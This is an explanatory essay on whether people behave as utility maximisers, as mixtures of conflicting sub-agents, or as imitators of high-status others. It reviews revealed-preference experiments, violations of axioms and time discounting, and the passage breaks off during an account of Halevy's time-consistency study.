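# Whether people act as utility maximisers, as mixtures of conflicting goals, or as imitators of high-status others

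## What it means to maximise utility, and the two rival descriptions

Economists usually describe a person as ranking the available options and choosing the highest. If the ranking is orderly enough, numbers can represent it, and the person acts as if maximising a single quantity, called utility. Much of economics and much theory about artificial agents rest on this description. It has two rivals. The first describes a person as a collection of sub-agents with different goals or degrees of patience, whose conflict decides what the person does. The second describes a person as mostly copying other people, especially those of high status. A sufficiently flexible utility function can reproduce whatever either rival predicts, so a fair comparison has to begin with what the utility description commits its defenders to.

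### From preferences to utility

The basic concept is preference, a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with two conditions on preferences. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers where the agent is indifferent. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, because the agent's preferences then rank all the options in a single list.

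The encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, so they don't yet show how much better Cardiff is. To measure that, we can offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and find the p at which the person is indifferent. If p is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This sum of each prize's utility times its probability is the lottery's expected utility.

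EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

With these utilities, one observed choice determines two others that nobody has observed. The same person must prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of only 1/2, and must give up Bangkok for a nine-in-ten chance of Cardiff.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences over lotteries fit the formula. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for a modest gain. Independence means that a prize that two lotteries offer with the same probability does not affect the choice between them.

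In its expected-utility form, the theory makes predictions that can turn out false, and people's choices often violate them. In a problem that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people take $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also take a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 over a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function over sums of money yields both choices, because the first requires 0.34u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

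A utility maximiser need not be selfish, because a utility function can rank outcomes by what happens to strangers, or by whether the agent had to lie to bring them about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the belief that maximisers are selfish comes from the prevalence of selfish preferences in economic models. The philosopher Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that a utility number marks only an option's place in a ranking, not the pleasure it brings. His example is Bonnie, who would enjoy an evening with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. In everyday speech she acts against her preference, but an economist would say that she preferred to stay at home, because "preference" in economics covers everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints.

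The maximiser does not need to calculate either. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish the economist's notion of rationality, which concerns only whether choices are consistent enough to fit a stable ranking, from the notion common in psychology and philosophy, which concerns the quality of the reasoning behind them. Someone who shops by habit, without thinking, can be rational in the first sense but not the second.

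### Rewards at different dates

Many of the choices that divide the three descriptions involve waiting. The standard treatment comes from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, set it out, a person at date t values a stream of consumption c at

U = u(cₜ) + D(1)u(cₜ₊₁) + D(2)u(cₜ₊₂) + …, where D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ.

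The discount function D gives the weight on a reward k periods away, and ρ is the discount rate. At 10 per cent a year, a reward one year away has a weight of about 0.91 and a reward two years away about 0.83. The weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period, which is why this is called exponential discounting.

That constant proportion has a testable consequence. An exponential discounter who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days must also prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today. Both of the later rewards carry the discount for the first 30 days, so it cancels, and each choice depends only on whether u(110)/(1 + ρ) is greater than u(100), with ρ now a daily rate. If the person also applies the same discount function at every date, a plan made in January still looks best in February unless some news has arrived. Planning one thing for a future date and choosing another when the date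 comes, without having learned anything relevant, is called time inconsistency.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a sum of this form. Economists adopted the formula anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, and little to evidence.

### Whether everything maximises something

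Redescribing the prizes can reconcile people's choices in Allais's lotteries with expected utility. A person who makes both choices may explain that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain $2,400. If we call that outcome "nothing, when I could have had $2,400" and assign it a lower utility than plain nothing, the contradiction disappears. The same method can remove violations of transitivity. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If we split x into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z", his preferences rank four options in order instead of forming a cycle.

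Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function. Whatever an agent does, it perfectly maximises the function U(h, a) that, for every possible history h of the world, equals 1 if the agent takes action a after h and 0 if it does not. Even a robot that constantly twitches maximises such a function, although it is hard to see the robot as having any preferences at all.

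Eight years earlier, Kaj Sotala had discussed the same construction as applied to people in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. He granted that some "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but objected that countless other kinds of model could too, and that this one encourages bad intuitions about beings whose preferences are unstable. As an alternative he described decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention wanders between the possible consequences of each option, support for the options builds up, and the person acts once support for one of them reaches a threshold. Such a model makes predictions about hesitation, for instance that people in a hurry will stick with the status quo more often than people with time to think.

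A commenter called mattnewport defended utility functions by pointing out that microeconomists assume a far simpler function than any real person's, yet still predict correctly that demand falls when a price rises and that price ceilings cause shortages. Sotala conceded that the model can be useful, so long as people remember that it is a simplification for certain situations. He may have conceded too much, because falling demand is weak evidence about any individual's utility function. A crowd of people who spent their budgets at random would also buy less of a good when its price rose.

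Another commenter, timtyler, offered a different defence. He proposed taking any model of a person, letting it pick an action, assigning that action utility 1 and all others utility 0, and then choosing the action with the highest utility. This turns every model into a utility model with almost no added complexity, which in his view gives theorists one framework for comparing humans with machines or with each other. One reply in the thread was that the action must be known before its utility can be assigned, so the function "enables no predictions". Sotala added that the original model would still be the interesting part. Both objections seem decisive against this construction, but they don't apply to mattnewport's simple functions.

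The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to the problem. Some theorists accept that any preferences can fit the theory and use it to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. This use is reasonable, but a framework that no behaviour could contradict cannot be tested against other descriptions of behaviour. Other theorists limit how finely outcomes may be described. The philosopher John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. A more empirical version weighs fit against simplicity, and allows a new distinction only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

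The claim that people maximise utility therefore has content only if the function is stable, reasonably simple and predictive. Hausman points out that stability is a further assumption, beyond completeness and transitivity. It means that the ranking behind last month's choices still holds this month. A simple function uses ordinary descriptions of outcomes, such as goods, sums and dates, and does not need a new clause for every choice that doesn't fit. A function is predictive if past choices determine future ones, as the indifference between Bangkok and the lottery determined the response to the coin toss. Simplicity comes in degrees, so there will be borderline cases. A term for regret might be worth including if it explained a hundred different choices, but not if it explained only Allais's two.

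Shah himself expected simple utility functions to produce goal-directed behaviour far more often than arbitrary ones do. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Fernandez accepted that everything maximises some utility function but held that Shah's argument misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Choices are coherent if a single, stable utility function could have produced them, and the connection is easier to see when that function must also be simple.

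### What each description predicts

A person with a stable and simple utility function is consistent across budgets and across dates. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she does not switch to the other next week at prices that leave both within reach, unless she has learned something or was indifferent all along. Experimenters can test this by giving people a series of budgets to spend. Her plans also survive the arrival of the date they were for. And she never pays merely to lose an option, since the best item on a shortened menu cannot be better than the best item on the full one. (Exceptions arise when other people react to the menu, as when a negotiator gains by having no room to give way.)

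The idea of a person divided against himself is older than Samuelson's formula. Frederick and colleagues trace it through earlier economists who treated choices over time as the joint product of conflicting motives. In 1834, John Rae contrasted the passion that an immediately available pleasure awakens with the habits of reflection and prudence that restrain it. Treating these motives as sub-agents with different degrees of patience leads to two predictions. First, the patient sub-agent may prevail while both rewards are far away but lose once the smaller reward is at hand, so the person's choice reverses although nothing relevant has changed. Second, if the patient sub-agent can foresee this, it has a reason to restrict the impatient one's choices, so people should want commitment devices, arrangements by which they restrict or penalise their own later choices.

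An exponential discounter would do neither, but a single agent whose discount function falls steeply at first and then more slowly could do both. Frederick and colleagues note that a preference for commitment can be evidence for a discount function of this shape. Reversals are therefore stronger evidence against exponential discounting than for sub-agents. The sub-agent description also has the problem illustrated by the twitching robot, because a theorist who may add a new sub-agent for every odd choice can explain anything.

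Older economics also considered status. In 1930, Irving Fisher listed fashion among the influences on saving and thought it drove some men to become millionaires and millionaires to live ostentatiously. More recently, the forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that people reliably learn what counts as high status in their own culture, however much its markers vary, and become motivated by that concept.

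Wanting status is compatible with the utility description, however, because someone who pursues rank consistently is a maximiser with rank in the utility function. The copying description makes a different prediction, that people's choices should follow the standing of whoever they are watching, even when the act they copy is useless. Useless acts help distinguish the two descriptions because people of high standing often know more than others, and a sensible maximiser would copy them for that reason alone.

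McGuigan's experiment with five-year-olds, in *The influence of model status on the tendency of young children to over-imitate*, shows how to separate the two. Each group of children watched one of four adults, who differed in status, use tools to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the adult's actions were unnecessary, and the box was transparent, so the children could see which ones. McGuigan concluded that young children copy selectively. If a child repeats a useless step after watching a high-status adult but omits it after watching a low-status one, a wish to learn how the box works doesn't explain the difference well. A defender of utility can still answer that the child wants the adult's approval, but that explains something only if the same wish also predicts what the child does in other situations.

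### Behaviour, mechanism and standard

"People maximise utility" can be a description of what people do, a claim about what goes on in their heads, or a standard for how they ought to choose. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Consistent spending supports the description but reveals little about the mechanism, since a person who always copied one consistent neighbour would spend just as consistently. Two sub-agents who always struck the same bargain would also look like a single agent with one goal. To find out what produces a choice, researchers have to change something that matters to one mechanism and not to the others, such as the status of the demonstrator or the delay before a reward.

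Utility maximisation as a standard for how people should choose is even further removed from how they actually choose. Hausman remarks that economists tell people how to choose, whereas chemists give no advice to benzene molecules. He compares violations of transitivity to mistakes in arithmetic, which do not show that the rules of arithmetic are wrong. The arguments that incoherent preferences expose a person to sure losses also concern how people should choose, not whether they do choose that way. The case for exponential discounting as a standard is weaker. Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from it generally do not regard their choices as errors, and need not be violating any principle they think they should uphold.

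## Choices from budgets: how consistent people are

The best evidence that people maximise utility comes from experiments in which they spend a series of budgets at changing prices. The experimenter checks whether a single ranking of the options could explain all of a person's purchases, without having to guess what that person likes. A mathematical result from 1967 makes that check possible for any finite list of choices.

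### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

If someone buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, economists say her choice reveals a preference for A. The preference is strict if B would have left her with money to spare, because she could have had everything in B and something extra. If she also buys B on another occasion when she could have afforded basket C, her choices reveal a preference for A over C.

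The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions among these preferences. If a person's choices reveal a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, she must never buy B when A is cheaper than B. Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets satisfies GARP, there is a single continuous and increasing utility function that each purchased basket maximises within its budget.

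The function may depend only on what is in the basket. Unlike the twitching robot's function, it cannot have a separate clause for every occasion, so real choices can fail the test. Suppose a person with an income of 10 buys 2 units of one good and 4 of another when their prices are 1 and 2. Later, with the same income but prices of 2 and 1, she buys 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second.

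| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10, bought | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| At prices (2, 1) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10, bought |

Each time, the basket she did not choose would have cost only 8. Her first purchase therefore reveals that she strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and her second reveals the opposite. No increasing utility function can rank each basket above the other.

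Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over dozens of choices, so researchers also measure how badly they violate it. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It counts a basket as available only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the person spent 10 each time and the other basket cost 8, so the contradiction remains for every e above 0.8. At 0.8, the other basket costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, a tie that GARP allows, so the index is 0.8.

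An index of 0.8 means that the purchases could have come from someone with a stable ranking who wasted up to a fifth of her budget. One ranking that fits is u(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y). Both of her baskets score 8 on it, and at either set of prices no basket costing 8 or less scores higher than that. With the same budget of 10, she could have bought 3⅓ units of each good and scored 10.

### A test on 1,182 Dutch adults

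Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from an internet panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking households of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a line on a graph and picked a position on it, which set how many points went into each of two accounts. A random draw with equal odds then selected one account, and only its points counted. The slope of the line varied from round to round, so the accounts acted as two goods with changing prices. At the end, the computer drew one round at random and paid the participant €0.25 for each point earned in it.

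The average index was 0.881. About 23 per cent of participants never violated GARP, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for treating someone as a maximiser. Random choice also scores above zero, so Choi and colleagues created a benchmark by simulating 25,000 participants who picked a random point on every line. All of the simulated participants violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. The real participants' average was therefore about two thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 per cent of the simulated ones.

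People can score high without having sensible goals, however. Someone who put every point into the first account, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1, because she would be maximising the points in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so putting more points into the more expensive one is a poor choice for anyone who likes money. The reverse split offers the same chances and costs less. Economists say the better option stochastically dominates the worse one.

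To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's data a mirror image with the accounts swapped. The purchases in the table above are mirror images of each other, so one decision to buy more of the expensive good was enough to create a contradiction. With the mirror images included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Many people therefore had a fairly consistent ranking that was hard to justify, or made errors that the ordinary test missed.

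Higher scores also went with greater wealth. For 517 households, Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person who managed the finances with the household's wealth outside pensions, holding income, education, occupation and family structure constant. A score one standard deviation higher went with 18 per cent more wealth, and the estimate ranged from 15 to 19 per cent across their specifications. Adding controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan barely changed it. This is a correlation, and a fairly imprecise one, but it suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the experiment.

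However, Choi and colleagues interpret consistency as an ability that some people have more of than others, which gives some reason to doubt that everyone maximises utility. On average, participants over 65 scored about five percentage points lower on consistency than those under 35 with similar characteristics, and participants with low incomes scored about three points lower than those with high incomes.

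### Whether consistency is a trait

If consistency is an ability, a person who scores well once should score well again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues tested this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022), using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. When they split the Dutch participants' choices into halves and scored each half separately, the reliability was 0.503. By the convention they followed, that is at the bottom of the moderate range (0.5 to 0.75), and anything lower is poor.

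In one of their own experiments, 148 people divided hypothetical money between themselves and a best friend at varying exchange rates. The reliability of the index was between 0.43 and 0.52 when participants repeated the task in the same session, and 0.51 for the 97 who returned about five months later. Changing only the display, from a graph to a slider or a list of options, reduced reliability to about 0.4.

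Nitsch and colleagues tentatively attribute these figures to a lack of differences between people. Most participants were highly consistent, so small errors were enough to change their ranking. They point out that this would be good for economic theory, because a utility function would then approximate most people's choices well. The explanation fits the Dutch data less well, since a tenth of that sample scored below 0.68 and each half contained only about a dozen choices, which leaves more room for error. The unreliability does not refute the link with wealth, because random error in a measure usually weakens its correlations, but it does make the index a poor tool for judging individuals.

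A harder test is whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent when they shop. For *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China for an experiment with 22 budgets, similar to the Dutch one. They compared the results with the same people's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years, using the chain's purchase records. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

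Despite the similar averages, far more people passed a test of approximate maximisation in the experiment than in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets fixed and shuffled the spending shares among them 10,000 times. They counted someone as an approximate maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produced a higher index than the real choices. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people qualified, compared with 23 per cent in the supermarket. The supermarket figure may be too low, because someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month has a simple and stable habit but may well fail the test, since shuffling hardly changes her choices. Still, the high supermarket scores are much weaker evidence of maximisation than they first appear.

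Scores were more closely related when the settings were alike. Among another 302 customers, scores for choices about risk had a correlation of 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger, and 0.31 with scores for choices about food. In the supermarket, correlations between different years were all below 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. They also found that the season, the time of day and discounts affected consistency in the supermarket. A shopper who prefers different vegetables in winter could be counted as inconsistent there, although few people would call that preference irrational.

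### What kind of inconsistency

The pattern of a person's GARP violations can help identify their cause. With two goods, every violation includes a pair of choices that directly contradict each other, as in the example above. With three goods, a person can avoid all such pairs and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle like this without a contradictory pair would suggest that she can compare any two options but that her preferences are not transitive. Complete preferences never produce a contradictory pair, even if they are intransitive, so such a pair rules out this explanation.

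In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) used this difference in an experiment with students at two Californian universities. Each student divided 50 budgets among three accounts, only one of which would pay, with equal probability. About 16 per cent never violated GARP, and 63 per cent had an index above 0.95. Every student who did violate it had at least one contradictory pair of choices. For all but four students, the adjustment needed to remove the contradictory pairs also removed every longer circle.

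This result counts against theories in which people have complete but intransitive preferences, including some well-known theories of regret. It is compatible with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, but it doesn't establish them, because a person who misreads the graph or clicks in the wrong place also produces contradictory pairs. In this experiment, those slips are hard to tell apart from real gaps in a ranking.

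Dembo and colleagues then tested how well narrower versions of the utility model fitted. The share of students scoring above 0.95 fell from 63 to 28 per cent when they required each student's utility function to respect stochastic dominance, and to 16 per cent when they required expected utility. For 85 per cent of students, violations of basic consistency and stochastic dominance together accounted for more of the departure from expected utility than violations of the independence axiom did. Most rival theories of risk were designed to relax independence, the axiom that Allais's lotteries violate, but doing so would have explained only the smaller part of the departure for most of these students.

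Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) also found that most people's choices fitted some utility function but not the more specific theory of subjective expected utility, in which people weigh outcomes by their own estimates of the probabilities. This was true of both a student sample and a broad sample of Americans. Most participants bought less of what became more expensive, but they didn't adjust in quite the way the theory requires.

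Passing GARP therefore doesn't show that the function behind a person's choices is simple. In *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026) took data from four budget experiments and fitted each participant's choices with a standard formula that allows for aversion to risk and disappointment, plus a term for random noise. Some people who never contradicted themselves still appeared noisy, because they were following a pattern that the formula could not represent. Economists who treat the noise term as a measure of poor decision-making would misjudge these people. But they aren't a clear success for utility maximisation either, until someone finds a reasonably simple function that predicts what they will do next.

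### Violations that people stand by

A defender of the utility model can reply that violations are slips, which people would correct if they noticed them. Letting people reconsider does not always make them more consistent. When Nitsch and colleagues showed participants some of their earlier choices and let them make changes, the average consistency index fell slightly. But the participants saw one choice at a time and were not told which choices conflicted.

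In an experiment published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with rules they had selected. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) describes and re-examines the experiment. Participants first chose which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Some were standard axioms, and others were controls that stated the opposite. A rule they selected could later determine a paid decision for them. Participants selected the standard axioms 85 per cent of the time and the controls 10 per cent of the time. They then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

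Many people changed their choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that a large share of violations are mistakes. Some participants will change an answer just because an experimenter has drawn attention to it, so the evidence comes from comparing standard axioms with control rules that state the opposite. People changed their choices to fit a standard axiom more often than to fit its opposite.

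Bayle and colleagues reproduced these results from the original data and then separated them by axiom. They found robust evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks an option from a menu still picks it after an option she didn't want is removed. They found no good evidence of this for stochastic dominance or the independence axiom for lotteries. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the original findings on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects. They suspect that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. That may be right for dominance, but it is less convincing for the independence axiom for lotteries, because other researchers have found that people keep violating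 it after hearing the arguments in its favour.

A group based partly in Bayreuth reached a less favourable verdict. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd control rules had made the standard axioms look better than they otherwise would. They removed the controls and let everyone revise, including participants who had never endorsed the axiom in question. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. One of their choices was between these two lotteries, whose prizes depend on the same random draw:

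| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries pay €30 with a probability of 20 per cent. The first pays €9 with a probability of 42 per cent and the second with a probability of 38 per cent, so the first dominates. Yet someone who takes the first and ends up in the last column gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret may knowingly take the second lottery. In an earlier experiment with payoffs of £10 and £3, 42 per cent of 90 participants took it.

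Herweg and colleagues called a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the axiom, and intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the axiom. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations that fitted one of these patterns were intentional. They could classify about half of their participants. Of these, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, another 24 per cent made only mistakes, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one axiom. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom they tested except stochastic dominance.

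The two papers disagree about transitivity, probably in large part because they use different lotteries. Lotteries designed to provoke regret will produce more deliberate violations than ordinary choices, so 70 per cent is not an estimate for everyday life. The safest conclusion is that people want their choices to be independent of irrelevant alternatives, that they want transitivity unless they have a specific reason to depart from it, and that many reject the independence axiom for lotteries. This is fairly favourable to the basic utility model, because GARP requires a transitive ranking but not the independence axiom. People who consistently avoid regret may still be maximising something, if we redescribe their prizes as we did Allais's.

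### One session and many dates

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, with the participant in one place and presumably one frame of mind. Choi and colleagues explain that this matters because a person's utility may depend on something other than the goods, such as the time. The choices will satisfy GARP if that circumstance stays fixed during the experiment, but may not if it changes between choices.

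Suppose a person always spends 20 per cent of her budget on the first good and 80 per cent on the second on Monday, and does the reverse on Friday. Each rule maximises a standard utility function, x^0.2 y^0.8 on Monday and x^0.8 y^0.2 on Friday. If she faced 25 budgets each day, she would score a perfect 1 on both days. But at prices of 1 and 2 on Monday she buys (2, 4), and at prices of 2 and 1 on Friday she buys (4, 2). These are the contradictory purchases from the table, so her index for the two days together cannot exceed 0.8.

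Two sub-agents who took charge on different days could produce this pattern, and an experiment on either day would find a perfectly consistent person. Comparing the scores from the two days would not reveal the sub-agents, since both scores would be 1, so the researcher has to pool the choices from both days and test them together. The supermarket data cover two years of pooled choices, which makes them the better evidence on stability despite their flaws, and most people in them failed the stricter test.

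Even a ranking of goods that never changed would not show how a person chooses between earlier and later rewards. Someone could rank meat and vegetables the same way for years and still break every plan to save money. To test for this, an experimenter has to ask people to choose between rewards at different dates, then ask them to choose again when the first date arrives.

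## Money now or later: what preference reversals show

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would also take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. An exponential discounter cannot have both preferences, because delaying both payments by 30 days reduces their values by the same factor. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example to show how a person can plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

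In the sub-agent description, a patient part of the person makes the plan and an impatient part breaks it. Much of the evidence for such reversals comes from experiments with money. Recent work suggests that much of this evidence reflects difficulty with arithmetic rather than impatience.

### Why only exponential discounting preserves plans

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on how long one must wait for it, exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to a change of plan. To see why, consider a person who gives a reward on day t the weight D(t) and a reward on the day before it the weight D(t − 1). Tomorrow both rewards will be a day closer, so their weights will be D(t − 1) and D(t − 2). If the ratio between the weights changes overnight, we can find two rewards that she ranks one way today and the other way tomorrow.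 She therefore keeps all her plans only if

D(t)/D(t − 1) = D(t − 1)/D(t − 2) = … = D(1)/D(0).

Each extra day of waiting then shrinks a reward's weight by the same proportion, as exponential discounting requires.

The result fails if discounting depends on anything besides the waiting time. Lattimore and Hutter allow the discount function to change with the agent's age, and show that the agent keeps to its plans as long as the relative weights it gives the remaining dates don't change. Someone who cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and not at all about later ones, meets this condition without discounting exponentially.

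If an agent's horizon moves forward with it, the agent can put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, or 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything.

### Two formulas that produce reversals

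The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people discount along a hyperbola:

V = A/(1 + kt)

Here A is the reward's value if received immediately, t is the delay and k measures impatience. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, traces the idea to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who found that subjects divide their choices between two streams of reward in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards in each stream are.

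Suppose that k is 0.2 per day and that value is proportional to money. Then $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28 today and $100 in 30 days is worth only $14.29, so she plans to wait for the $110. The hyperbola produces the reversal, but only for someone extremely impatient. She takes the $100 today only if k is above 0.1, which makes $100 in 30 days worth less than $25 to her now.

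The economist David Laibson's beta-delta formula avoids this problem. It adds one parameter to exponential discounting:

U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

Delta is an ordinary exponential discount factor. Beta, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that does not happen now, which economists call present bias. With a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, the person doesn't mind waiting between any two future dates, but she still reverses her choice:

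| Day of choice | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 |

With a delta of 1, any beta below 100/110, or about 0.91, gives the same result.

Ainslie objects that economists adopted this formula for its mathematical convenience and that it does not easily explain how people resist temptation. He points to an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one. Students were much more likely to choose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they expected to make each one separately. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this because the curve is fairly flat at long delays, so distant rewards still add noticeably to the total. If k is 0.9, four rewards of 10 arriving after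 10, 20, 30 and 40 days have a total value of 1 + 0.526 + 0.357 + 0.270 ≈ 2.15. With an exponential curve that also sets the first reward's value at 1, the total is only 1.11.

However, the beta-delta formula makes the same prediction if delta is high enough. Suppose the person in the table faces five choices between $100 and $110, spread over several weeks. If she makes them all today, the smaller sums are worth 100 + 4 × 70 = 380 and the larger ones 5 × 77 = 385, so she picks the larger ones. Ainslie would answer that a delta close to 1 itself needs an explanation, since people are born impatient. Under either formula, a single agent can become more patient by grouping its choices, so self-control alone is not a sign of a separate, patient sub-agent.

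Two exponential discounters can also produce a reversal if we average their valuations. Suppose one does not discount at all and the other discounts by 20 per cent a day. On average, they value $110 tomorrow at (110 + 88)/2 = $99, which is less than $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further away, the impatient one values them at almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the patient one. It is about $50 for $100 in 30 days and $55 for $110 in 31 days. The two discounters could be sub-agents in one person or two participants whose answers a researcher has pooled.

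Random variation in one person's discounting could also cause preference reversals. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) presents such a model, which can account for the reversals and includes the beta-delta formula as a limiting case. We can therefore infer little from a reversal alone about what is going on inside the person.

### Falling impatience and changes of mind

In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 today. Crawford's *Now or Later?* (2014) reports that the typical answers were $20 in one month and $100 in ten years. These answers imply discount rates of 345 per cent a year for the month and 19 per cent a year for the decade. An exponential discounter who wanted $20 after one month would have wanted about 15 quadrillion dollars after ten years.

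A single hyperbola doesn't fit Thaler's figures either, at least if value is proportional to money. The one-month answer implies a k of about 0.011 per day and the ten-year answer a k of about 0.0016, so impatience fell even faster with delay than a hyperbola predicts. Kirby and Herrnstein came closer to the classic reversal in experiments published in 1995. Most participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter.

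These experiments show that impatience falls with delay, but not that anyone changes their mind as time passes. Suppose a student takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow because she doubts that the experimenter will come back. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 because both require her to trust him. If he does return on day 30, she may trust him enough to wait another day, as she planned.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties of preferences that are easy to confuse. Preferences are stationary if today's ranking of two payments depends only on their sizes and the time between them, not on how far away they are. They are time-invariant if a person judges a given wait the same way whenever she is choosing. They are time-consistent if her ranking of two payments on fixed dates never changes as those dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. Falling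 impatience violates stationarity, so it implies a change of mind only if preferences are time-invariant, as Strotz's result assumes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, and gives an example of someone who violates stationarity without ever disagreeing with her future self.

Halevy tested all three properties with first-year economics students in Vancouver. Each student stated how much money in one week they would accept in place of $100 today, and how much in five weeks they would accept in place of $100 in four. Four weeks later, the students chose again between an immediate $100 and a larger sum a week later. The payment dates were the same as in the second question, so Halevy could see directly who had changed their mind.

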